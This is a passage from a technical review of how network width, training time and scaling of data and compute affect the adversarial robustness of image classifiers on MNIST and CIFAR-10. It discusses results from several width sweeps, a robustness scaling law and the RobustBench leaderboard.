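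When all the inputs form one isoperimetric cluster, the theorem has less practical meaning than the formula suggests. The distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has Lipschitz constant 1, so it is almost constant across the cluster. If S is much larger than 1/√d, that distance has the same sign for nearly every new input, and the classifier puts nearly everything in one class. Even a perfect linear boundary through the centre of a Gaussian cloud has an S of only about 0.8/√d, or 0.03 in 784 dimensions. The theorem is more relevant when the inputs form several well-separated clusters, and von Berg and colleagues say it extends to that case.

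They also trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. The average distance to the boundary grew with width. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks still classified only about half the test images correctly, and their stability levelled off at larger widths.

### How parameters can be both necessary and harmful

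Under the law of robustness, a smooth model that fits below the noise level must have at least about nd parameters, but having that many does not guarantee smoothness. Bombari and colleagues (2023), cited by Peter and by von Berg and colleagues, proved that some networks in the neural tangent kernel regime become smooth once they have about nd parameters, whereas random-feature models stay non-robust however large they get.

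The law is compatible with the harmful effects of extra parameters described in earlier sections, because it concerns which functions a class contains, whereas those effects depend on which function the training method selects. In very wide random-feature networks, for example, extra parameters make a nearly flat fit possible, and adversarial training selects it over a useful one.

The law also does not imply that fitting the noise is wise. If the true function has a simple form, a model whose training error stops at the noise level can be as smooth as that function with few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid the law's conclusion and cite supporting experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). The theorems on early stopping for wide networks also support this approach. A designer who keeps the training error at the noise level can therefore choose the number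 of parameters for other reasons.

This reply only partly covers the classification results. They apply when the training error is below R*, and R* can be positive even if every label is correct, because the class may contain no classifier that matches the truth. A learner can still avoid the bound by stopping at a training error near R*. But there may be no label noise to avoid fitting, and the designer doesn't know R*. For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a test accuracy of about 50% shows only that R* is at most about 50%, so stopping at that training error could leave many correctly labelled training images misclassified.

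Widening a network can also lower R*, since a larger class of functions may contain a better classifier. If R* reaches zero, the theorem no longer applies. More parameters could then improve robustness by letting the network represent the true classes more accurately, rather than by letting it fit noise smoothly. An increase in stability with width is not enough to tell which of the two occurred.

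## Controlled experiments with wider networks

A training recipe that suits a narrow network can work poorly for a wide one, so a fair comparison may need a different penalty or stopping time for each width. The experiments in this section add units or channels, whereas the two-layer test in the latent-variable model added input features. Most use CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

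### Networks too small to train against attacks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke later compared with the law of robustness. The smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. Mądry's team repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated these changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training, which alters an image step by step and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed radius.

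After adversarial training, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. With ten digits, a constant answer is right about 10% of the time, which explains the 10% robust accuracy at the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's comparison. The adversarial training loss fell as the networks grew.

Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A simple boundary can separate the training points, but a boundary that must also stay outside a small box around each point has to bend much more. They compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. The wide network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Later researchers used wide networks by default for adversarial training.

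These results show that a network can be too small for adversarial training. They provide less evidence about overparameterisation, because the small networks fail by underfitting. Whether more parameters help a network that already fits the attacked training images is a separate question.

### Accuracy and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied that question. (They are a different group from Wu, Huang and Zhang, who extended the law of robustness.) Their training objective puts an adjustable weight λ on the damage an attacker can do:

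$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)-\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Most of their experiments use TRADES, a variant that replaces the second term with a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted class probabilities.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no attack changes its prediction. Wu and colleagues measure the second condition separately as perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack. Incorrect predictions count too, so a network that gives every image the same label has perfect stability.

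Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. The parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, from about half a million to about 46 million, so even the narrowest network has around nine parameters per training image. At λ = 6, the value the TRADES paper recommends, stability fell from 69.3% at width 1 to 68.3% at width 5 and 67.3% at width 10. They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation.

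Their averages also determine how many images fall into each combination of correct and stable, which gives a different impression.

| Share of test images, λ = 6 | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable (robust accuracy) | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Correct but unstable | 28.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Wrong but stable | 21.5% | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

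Between widths 1 and 10, the share of images with a stable correct answer rises by 6.4 points. Overall stability falls only because the share with a stable wrong answer drops by 8.4 points, which is not a drawback. Among correctly classified images, the fraction that stay correct under attack is about the same at both widths (63% and 64%).

With ordinary adversarial training at λ = 1, the fraction of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10. Some of this fall may be because the extra images that a wide network classifies correctly are harder ones, close to the boundary between classes. Robust accuracy still rises, from 48.0% to 50.1%.

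The main evidence that widening can lower robust accuracy is that, at λ = 6, accuracy under PGD falls from 54.5% at width 5 to 54.2% at width 10. This drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.4 points across repeated training runs at width 10. It also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested the λ = 6 networks against three other attacks: Carlini–Wagner, which works on the difference between class scores; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary; and Square, which makes random changes without using gradients. The width-10 network did better than the width-5 network under all three, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the width-5 network again did better under PGD but worse under the other three attacks.

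### A stronger penalty for wider networks

The best value of λ rises with width. Each entry in the following table gives standard accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD, for networks trained with TRADES.

| λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.3% / 47.8% | 84.4% / 54.5% | 84.9% / 54.2% |
| 9 | 73.8% / 48.0% | 82.8% / 55.3% | 84.1% / 55.3% |
| 12 | 72.3% / 47.9% | 81.6% / 55.6% | 83.6% / 56.0% |
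| 15 | 71.0% / 47.2% | 80.7% / 55.5% | 82.8% / 56.0% |
| 18 | 70.1% / 47.0% | 80.0% / 55.4% | 82.2% / 56.4% |
| 21 | 69.0% / 46.3% | 79.3% / 55.3% | 81.7% / 56.1% |

Robust accuracy peaks at λ = 9, 12 and 18 for the three widths. Researchers had usually tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which lowers robust accuracy by 2.25 points at width 10. With the best λ for each width, increasing the width from 5 to 10 raises robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

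Each column is also a learned tradeoff curve, with λ in place of the training radius. Comparing networks along a row mixes two effects, because the same λ puts networks of different widths at different places on their curves. We can avoid this by comparing networks with equal standard accuracy. At 82.8% standard accuracy, the width-5 network has a robust accuracy of 55.3% and the width-10 network 56.0%. The width-5 curve is far above the width-1 curve, since even at λ = 21 the width-5 network has higher standard and robust accuracy than every width-1 network. So most of the benefit comes from increasing the width from 1 to 5, and increasing it from 5 to 10 still helps a little.

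Testing six values of λ on a large network takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues propose tuning λ on a thin network and recording the ratio of its ordinary loss to its robustness term at the end of training. They then train a wide network, raising λ whenever its ratio falls below the recorded one. At width 10, this procedure settled on λ = 16.4 and reached 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for the full search.

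They also tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. The width-10 network reached 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES model. With extra unlabelled training images, increasing the width of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised the AutoAttack figure from 60.0% to 61.8%.

### How long to train

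Training time can matter more than width. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 100 and 150 passes. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. Standard test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so someone tracking only standard accuracy would have missed the rise in robust test error.

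This is robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues found on every dataset they tried, including ImageNet. When they kept training a published robust ImageNet model, its robust error rose from 62.7% at its best point to 85.5%. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their training runs and traced it to falling perturbation stability, since standard accuracy held up.

Early stopping avoids most of the damage. To test whether they could choose when to stop without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, whose published result had relied on early stopping too. Weight penalties and the common ways of varying the training images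 did not do significantly better than early stopping alone, even when combined with it. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional unlabelled images did significantly better, with a robust error of 40.2%.

Rice and colleagues then varied the width of a 28-layer network. For each width, they report the result at the best checkpoint and the average over the last five epochs.

| Width factor | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
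|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and lowers the final robust error by 2.6 points. But stopping the narrower network early lowers it by 8.2 points and saves computation. The wider network overfits slightly less, but its robust error still rises by 7.0 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

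As width increased, the final error traced a double-descent curve. It fell, rose and fell again, and it kept falling beyond a width factor of 5. Unlike in the linear models, the peak came well before the networks were large enough to fit every attacked training image. The error at the best checkpoint fell with width throughout. Early stopping thus removed the peak, as the best ridge penalty does in linear regression.

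Unequal training times can also distort a comparison in the other direction. In von Berg and colleagues' width experiments, the narrowest MNIST networks needed up to seven passes over the training images to fit 99% of them, while the widest needed only two. In some of these sweeps, the average distance to the decision boundary did not rise steadily with width. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to the wide networks' shorter training, because ordinary training keeps pushing the boundary away from the images even after the network classifies them correctly. When every network trained for seven passes, the distance rose with width over the whole range. It also rose among very wide networks, up to 16,384 units per layer, which all needed about the same number of passes.

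Longer training helped in that case and hurt in Rice and colleagues' experiments. The two cases differ in training method and in length of training, since seven passes is still very early. A width sweep with a fixed stopping time may therefore favour either the narrow or the wide networks.

### Where the extra parameters go

Networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robustness. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained variants of the 34-layer network with width factor 10. This network has three successive stages, each a group of residual blocks. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, for a total of 125 networks.

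Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than ones with over 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by about 6 points among networks with about 20 million. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust of the 125 networks had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of the standard 5-5-5 network, which ranked 45th. Huang and colleagues measured robustness on the test images, so the top network's lead is probably partly luck, and the pattern shared by the top five is better evidence than the top result alone.

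Changing one stage at a time gave the same pattern. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Cutting the width of the last stage from 10 to 4 worked about as well as removing blocks and left only 17 million parameters. But removing the last stage entirely left robust accuracy 2 points below the standard network's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more parameters do not necessarily improve robustness, which is true of parameters in the last stage. But when they scaled all the widths together in the design with the narrow last stage, robustness improved with size throughout.

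| Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

The first quadrupling of parameters adds 3.2 points of robust accuracy, and the last one, from 17 to 68 million, adds 0.4. Standard accuracy keeps rising a little longer. The table gives no evidence that the largest network is worse than a smaller one of the same shape.

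The new shape's advantage over a conventional network shrinks under a stronger attack. At about 67 million parameters and with ordinary adversarial training, the advantage was 2.3 points under PGD but 0.9 points under AutoAttack, both measured at the best checkpoint.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) suggests that training affects the distance to the decision boundary more than architecture does. It compares a ResNet-50 with a much larger wide residual network, WRN-70, under the same training procedure. The typical distance was similar in both. Changing the settings of adversarial training had a larger effect than changing the network, and switching from ordinary to adversarial training had a far larger effect than either. The two networks differ in depth and design as well as width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

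### Does width make a network steeper?

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability of wide networks to a larger local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss within the attack radius of an image. They prove that this slope is at most of order √(mH) for a network with H layers of m units that stays close to its random starting weights. Because this bound grows with width, they infer that wider networks are less stable.

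An upper limit on the slope can rise with width even if the slope doesn't, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the slope during TRADES training. It was larger in wider networks. However, they used the same training recipe for every width, and their results indicate that a fixed λ is too weak for a wide network. The larger slope could therefore be due to the weak penalty as much as the width.

Huang and colleagues offer a similar bound for networks with random Gaussian weights:

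$$L\ \le\ \prod_{j}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. If σⱼ stays fixed, the bound grows with width. But common starting schemes make σⱼ proportional to 1/√hⱼ₋₁, precisely to stop the signal from growing. With σⱼ equal to 1/√hⱼ₋₁ and all layers equally wide, each factor is 2 at any width, and the bound grows only with depth. The bound also describes random weights, and training changes them.

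In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reach a different conclusion about width. They measure average rather than worst-case robustness, and prove that width reduces it in underparameterised networks but increases it in overparameterised ones. They also show that width helps two-layer networks when training changes their internal features, which happens outside the lazy regime.

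In their results, the effect of depth in the lazy regime depends on the scale of the starting weights. Depth helps under LeCun initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer, but hurts under He initialisation, which doubles that variance. The doubling compensates for the ReLU units, which on average discard half of the squared signal at each layer. Under LeCun initialisation, the signal after ten layers is about 32 times smaller than under He, so part of the apparent benefit of depth may come from the network's output becoming flat.

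### Attacks that fail on large networks

Mądry and colleagues' final MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 95.6% against a single gradient step, 93.2% against 40 steps and 89.3% against the best of 20 attempts of 100 steps each. If an attack works less well on wide networks than on narrow ones, a sweep over network widths will show a false gain in robustness.

A plausible reason is that classification networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which hardly changes once the network is confident. In a two-class problem where the correct class leads by 20 in score, the gradient of the loss is about two billionths of the gradient of the score difference. Rounding errors can then make the attack fail, even if the decision boundary is close. Wide networks often fit the data more confidently, so they may be more prone to this.

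*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that as a network got wider, its gradients shrank and it resisted simple gradient attacks better, but it did not resist the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper concludes that capacity brings no real robustness.

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated the early width experiments on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and again found that wider networks were more robust. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, objected that neither Borji nor Mądry and colleagues had checked whether PGD was working properly on the large networks. They suspected that failed attacks might explain why the literature disagrees about overparameterisation.

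The researchers trained ten widths each of a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and ten widths of a residual network on CIFAR-10. They used no adversarial examples in training and kept each network's checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out images. They then attacked 1,000 test images with Euclidean PGD and ran a diagnostic tool that checks for six known symptoms of a failing attack. They also used AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack.

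The wider networks had clearly lower error under attack in all three families. The diagnostic tool found no failures in the attacks, and AutoAttack gave the same trend, so the benefit of width on these networks is not an artefact of any known kind of weak attack. In two of the three families, the more robust networks also had smaller estimates of their steepest slope, which supports this conclusion.

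The same result weakens Gupta and colleagues' suspicion that PGD's failure explains the disagreement in the literature, because it suggests PGD was working all along. Many of the contrary findings come from theory or from adversarially trained networks, which Gupta and colleagues did not test. Ordinary training also gives almost no protection at the usual radius, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, so width mainly helps against small attacks.

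A large model can also look robust because the test involves no adversary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models fail less often, but it averages over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which are designed to find a model's worst case.

### The sweeps side by side

| Study | Data | Networks and training | Attack or measure | Effect of greater size |
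|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | Convolutional, adversarial training | PGD, 0.3 per pixel | Smallest networks collapse; adversarial training loss then falls |
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 28-layer wide residual, adversarial training | PGD, 8/255 | Robust error falls at the best checkpoint; double descent at the end |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 34-layer wide residual, TRADES | PGD, 8/255 | Robust accuracy rises, then levels off at λ = 6; rises throughout at the best λ |
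| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 34-layer wide residual with a narrow last stage, adversarial training | PGD, 8/255 | Robust accuracy rises, then levels off |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Same depth, only the last stage widened | PGD, 8/255 | Robust accuracy falls beyond a moderate width |
| Gupta and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Three families, ordinary training | Euclidean PGD, AutoAttack | Error under attack falls |
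| von Berg and colleagues | MNIST | Fully connected, ordinary training | Distance to the boundary | Distance rises when training times are equal |

In the table, width clearly hurts only when the last stage alone is widened. None of the sweeps reproduces the steady rise in adversarial risk that Hassani and Javanmard calculated for very wide random-feature networks. Unlike those networks, the adversarially trained networks here learn their early layers, and their figures usually come from the best checkpoint instead of the exact minimum of the training loss. Rice and colleagues' final checkpoints are the closest test of long training, and in them too the widest network did better than the usual one.

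Research in 2026 has added little on adversarially trained networks of realistic size. *Concave Certificates* (2026) describes adversarial training of small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs for each attack radius. The generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy, did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper, although many theoretical bounds would allow it to. This result does not show how width or depth affected robustness itself.

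### Change in risk and distance from the frontier

The optimal frontier for photographs is unknown, so a width sweep cannot measure the frontier gap, but it can sometimes measure how much the gap changes. The best tradeoff any classifier could achieve on CIFAR-10 depends on the images and the attack, not on the width of the network being tested. If a wider network has higher robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy, its frontier gap is therefore smaller by the difference. In Wu and colleagues' results at a standard accuracy of 82.8%, increasing the width from 5 to 10 reduces the gap by 0.6 points.

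Whether that gain is large depends on the best possible robust accuracy at that point, which is unknown. The wider network would have closed about an eighth of the gap if that accuracy were 60%, but only about a fiftieth if it were 90%. Yang and colleagues' finding that image classes are well separated points towards the higher figure, in which case robust accuracy at every width tested falls short of the best possible by much more than it varies between widths.

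If the frontier includes only networks of a given width, it improves as width increases, so a wide network can be more robust than a narrow one and still fall further short of its own frontier. For example, if no setting of the weights in Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks could do better under attack than always giving the same answer, then adversarial training brought those networks to the most robust point of their own frontier, even though they were useless as classifiers.

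The sweeps also keep the training set fixed, so each added parameter lowers the number of samples per parameter. They can show that robust accuracy improves despite this, but not how much more a wide network would gain if the data grew with it. Measuring that requires scaling network size and data together.

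## Patterns across many trained models

To measure how robustness changes when network size and data grow together, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula relating test loss to network size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the usual attack, which changes each pixel value by up to 8/255.

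### Fitting the law

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators trained on those photographs to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones. They measured the quality of each synthetic set by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven sets had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65.

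They then trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images. Nearly every image appeared only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise particular images. All runs used TRADES with the robustness weight λ set to 5, and the test loss L combines standard and adversarial performance in the same proportions. If p is the number of parameters, n the number of training images and F the FID, their main formula is

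$$L=\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third remains however large p and n become, and it grows as the synthetic images get worse. The exponent −0.28 means that adding more images also helps less when the images are poor.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated five of the constants from 40 training runs on the best images, then estimated the two exponents on 1 + F from runs on three other image sets. The formula predicted the losses on two sets left out of the fit. The linear formula 125.75 − 74.96L converts the loss L to robust accuracy under PGD, in percent.

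Training takes about 7,822pn arithmetic operations, compared with about 6pn for a language model, where n counts tokens (words or pieces of words). Each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one because it includes generating the attacks. Most of the remaining difference is because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average by these figures.

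### A network too large for its training budget

A fixed compute budget fixes the product pn, so a larger network must train on fewer images. The loss is then lowest when the size and data terms are almost equal, because their exponents are almost equal. The best earlier network of this type, from 2023, had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that it was too large for its budget. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on about 340 million images.

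The table applies the formula to both networks and to the paper's largest network, assuming an FID of 1.65. The size and data columns show the formula's first two terms, converted to percentage points of robust accuracy. The conversions and ratios are calculated from the published constants.

| Parameters | Images seen | Images per parameter | Lost to limited size | Lost to limited data | Robust accuracy, formula | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
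|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.4 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| 79 million | 340 million | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 73.7% | 73.71% |

Limited data lowered the 2023 network's accuracy almost twice as much as limited size did. The smaller network loses 1.6 points more in the size column but 2.0 points less in the data column, so the formula predicts a net gain of 0.4 points. The measured gain was 0.9 points, but this compares single training runs, and repeated runs in the TRADES width sweep had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The saving in parameters is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, since the smaller network has less than a third as many parameters and uses less than a third of the compute to make predictions.

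PGD accuracy is usually about a point higher than AutoAttack accuracy, so all three networks did roughly a point better than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that their training data included some real photographs (one for every seven synthetic images for the two newer networks shown here).

### Images per parameter

The 2023 network was overparameterised, with 0.4 images per parameter, whereas its smaller rival had 4.3. According to the formula, surplus parameters do not make a network less robust. The size term always falls as p grows, so at a fixed number of images a larger network is always better. Increasing the smaller network to 267 million parameters while keeping its 340 million images would add about 1.6 points, even though the number of images per parameter would fall to 1.3. The 2023 network was too large only because the same computation would have achieved more with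 a smaller network and more data.

Bartoldson and colleagues chose a formula whose two terms can only decrease, so it cannot represent harm from extra parameters, such as double descent or a rise in risk at extreme width. They report that it still fits their data well, which is some evidence against a large harmful effect between 6 and 316 million parameters under their training recipe.

The fit also excluded runs that combined a network under 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because small networks did worse than predicted on large, high-quality datasets. The 79-million-parameter network falls in this range, so its success tested the law outside the data used to fit it. Including the omitted runs barely changed the constants.

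With the rounded constants, the best size for the 2023 budget is about 93 million parameters, or roughly three images per parameter. By this formula, the best ratio of images to parameters rises by only about 5% for every tenfold increase in computation. A simpler method uses only the best run at each level of computation. For one of the better image sets, this method gives a best network size that grows as computation to the power 0.56 and a best number of images that grows as computation to the power 0.43, so the ratio instead falls by about a quarter for every tenfold increase. With the worst images, the powers are 0.73 and 0.27. With better data, it is therefore better to train smaller networks on more images.

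The number of samples also depends on what we count as one. The largest network was trained on 500 million images, but these included only 300 million different synthetic ones, fewer than its 366 million parameters. If we count only the photographs used to train the generators, it had one sample per 7,000 parameters. The theorems in earlier sections treat the n samples as separate draws from the true distribution. Synthetic images are separate draws from the generator's distribution instead, so adding more cannot correct the generator's mistakes.

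### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only the constant 0.48 remains in the formula, which gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%. With unlimited images from the best available generator, the maximum is about 84%. An alternative formula from the same work treats data quality differently and replaces 0.48 with 0.52, which lowers the 90% maximum to about 87%. All three estimates assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues well beyond the 74% that the best network reached.

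Even if the estimated ceiling is right, approaching it by scaling is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the computation they used for their largest network.

The ceiling resembles the lowest point of the optimal frontier because it assumes unlimited data and computation. But the linear-regression frontier depends on the data distribution and the attack, while the ceiling is a constant fitted to wide residual networks trained with one method and a single value of λ. A better architecture or training method could therefore raise the ceiling on the same photographs. The law also predicts only one point on a tradeoff curve, so it does not show how much standard accuracy a designer could exchange for robustness.

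### Human accuracy as a yardstick

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on attacked images to find out whether the ceiling reflects a limit of the problem. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and then the originals. On average, they correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals.

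If people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. GPT-4, tested in the same way, would reach 85.31%.

The team then removed the images where the attack seemed to have destroyed the evidence for the original class. They kept an image if at least two of the four participants (the three people and GPT-4) classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This excluded 727 images, and in 39% of them the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had created a recognisable picture of something else. On the remaining images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, and the human estimate was 96.46%.

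Some of the network's apparent failures are therefore reasonable answers to images that no longer show the original object. But the human figure may overstate human robustness, and it is not a robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool this network, and an attacker who could do the same for a person might find more damaging ones. The calculation also assumes that people make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw.

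The best possible classifier could also do better than people. Yang and colleagues found that image classes are well separated, so a classifier could, in principle, identify an attacked image's original class even where a person sees something else. Human accuracy of about 90% therefore does not establish where the frontier lies, and it may match the fitted ceiling partly by coincidence.

### More computation with the same data

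In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, training loss, training length and number of attack steps. Some runs also used a million synthetic images. They divided the range of computation into 19 bins, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and found that accuracy among these networks grew as computation to the power 0.01.

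A tenfold increase in computation would therefore add about 1.4 points to a starting accuracy of 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 3 points for the same increase, starting from the 79-million-parameter network, if the extra computation goes to both network size and data. The comparison is rough because the training methods and starting points differ, but we would expect a smaller gain when the extra computation goes into reusing at most about a million images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that network size had a greater effect when synthetic data were available.

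Their results have some weaknesses, which they mostly acknowledge. One configuration reached 59.92% robust accuracy, but the original paper reported 63.58% for the same setup, and they couldn't find the cause of the gap. They didn't repeat any training runs, so the exponent has no error bars. They also used some of the test images to choose each network's stopping point, which could slightly inflate the accuracies.

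Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effect of data from that of computation more directly. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and doubled the number of passes each time they halved the data, which kept computation constant. Every layer of these networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes it possible to prove that no attack below a given size changes a prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with a correct prediction and such a proof, here for Euclidean attacks of up to 36/255.

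Doubling the data reliably added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Increasing computation with the data fixed helped much less, and the gains shrank as training got longer. Without the usual random alterations of the training images, the networks could fit the training set almost perfectly, even with a certified margin, but they did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that network capacity is not what currently limits robustness. They expect larger networks to become useful with far more data. In their experiments with a million generated images, the gains diminished when the network stayed the same size.

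They also prove that a shortage of data can account for almost the entire frontier gap. In their example, every input coordinate but the last is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but a small attack can erase that coordinate. A classifier that applies the rule to the other coordinates is both accurate and robust, so the frontier is a single point at zero error.

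But to learn the rule, the learner must see almost every combination. With 17 coordinates, there are 65,536 combinations of signs, and 1,000 samples cover at most 1.5% of them. The labels of the rest are effectively coin tosses, so no learner can average more than about 51% robust accuracy, however many parameters it has.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. An attacker can easily erase features this faint. When the images kept only the 16 strongest directions and these faint ones, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified robust accuracy was 35%, compared with 62% for the full images. Robust learning needs the intermediate features, which seem to take more examples to learn.

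### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network was still first on CIFAR-10, and their 79-million-parameter network was third. The second-placed entry adds a processing step to the first-placed network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranked lower because the leaderboard also counts other attacks, and a stronger one reduced its score to 73.10%. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites such tests so that defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack.

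Most entries differ in several ways at once, but some papers have entries for more than one network size. Each row of the next table comes from one paper, and the figures are the best known robust accuracies from RobustBench. The ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the other two networks have 36 million and 267 million.

| Synthetic images | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
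| 1 million (2021) | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million (2021) | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 or 50 million from a better generator (2023) | not listed | 67.3% | 70.7% |

In the last row, the smaller network used 20 million images and the larger one 50 million. In the first two rows, where both networks used the same number of images, going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds 3.5 and 2.7 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives 2.9 points for the same change. The 36-million-parameter network from 2023 scores higher than both of the 267-million-parameter networks from 2021, so better data and training can outweigh a sevenfold difference in size.

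Leaderboards are a poor basis for a general law. Researchers submit the networks that worked, so a large network that failed would not appear. The largest networks also often receive the most data and tuning. All entries are tested on the same 10,000 images, so years of selecting improvements on those images may have slightly inflated the top scores.

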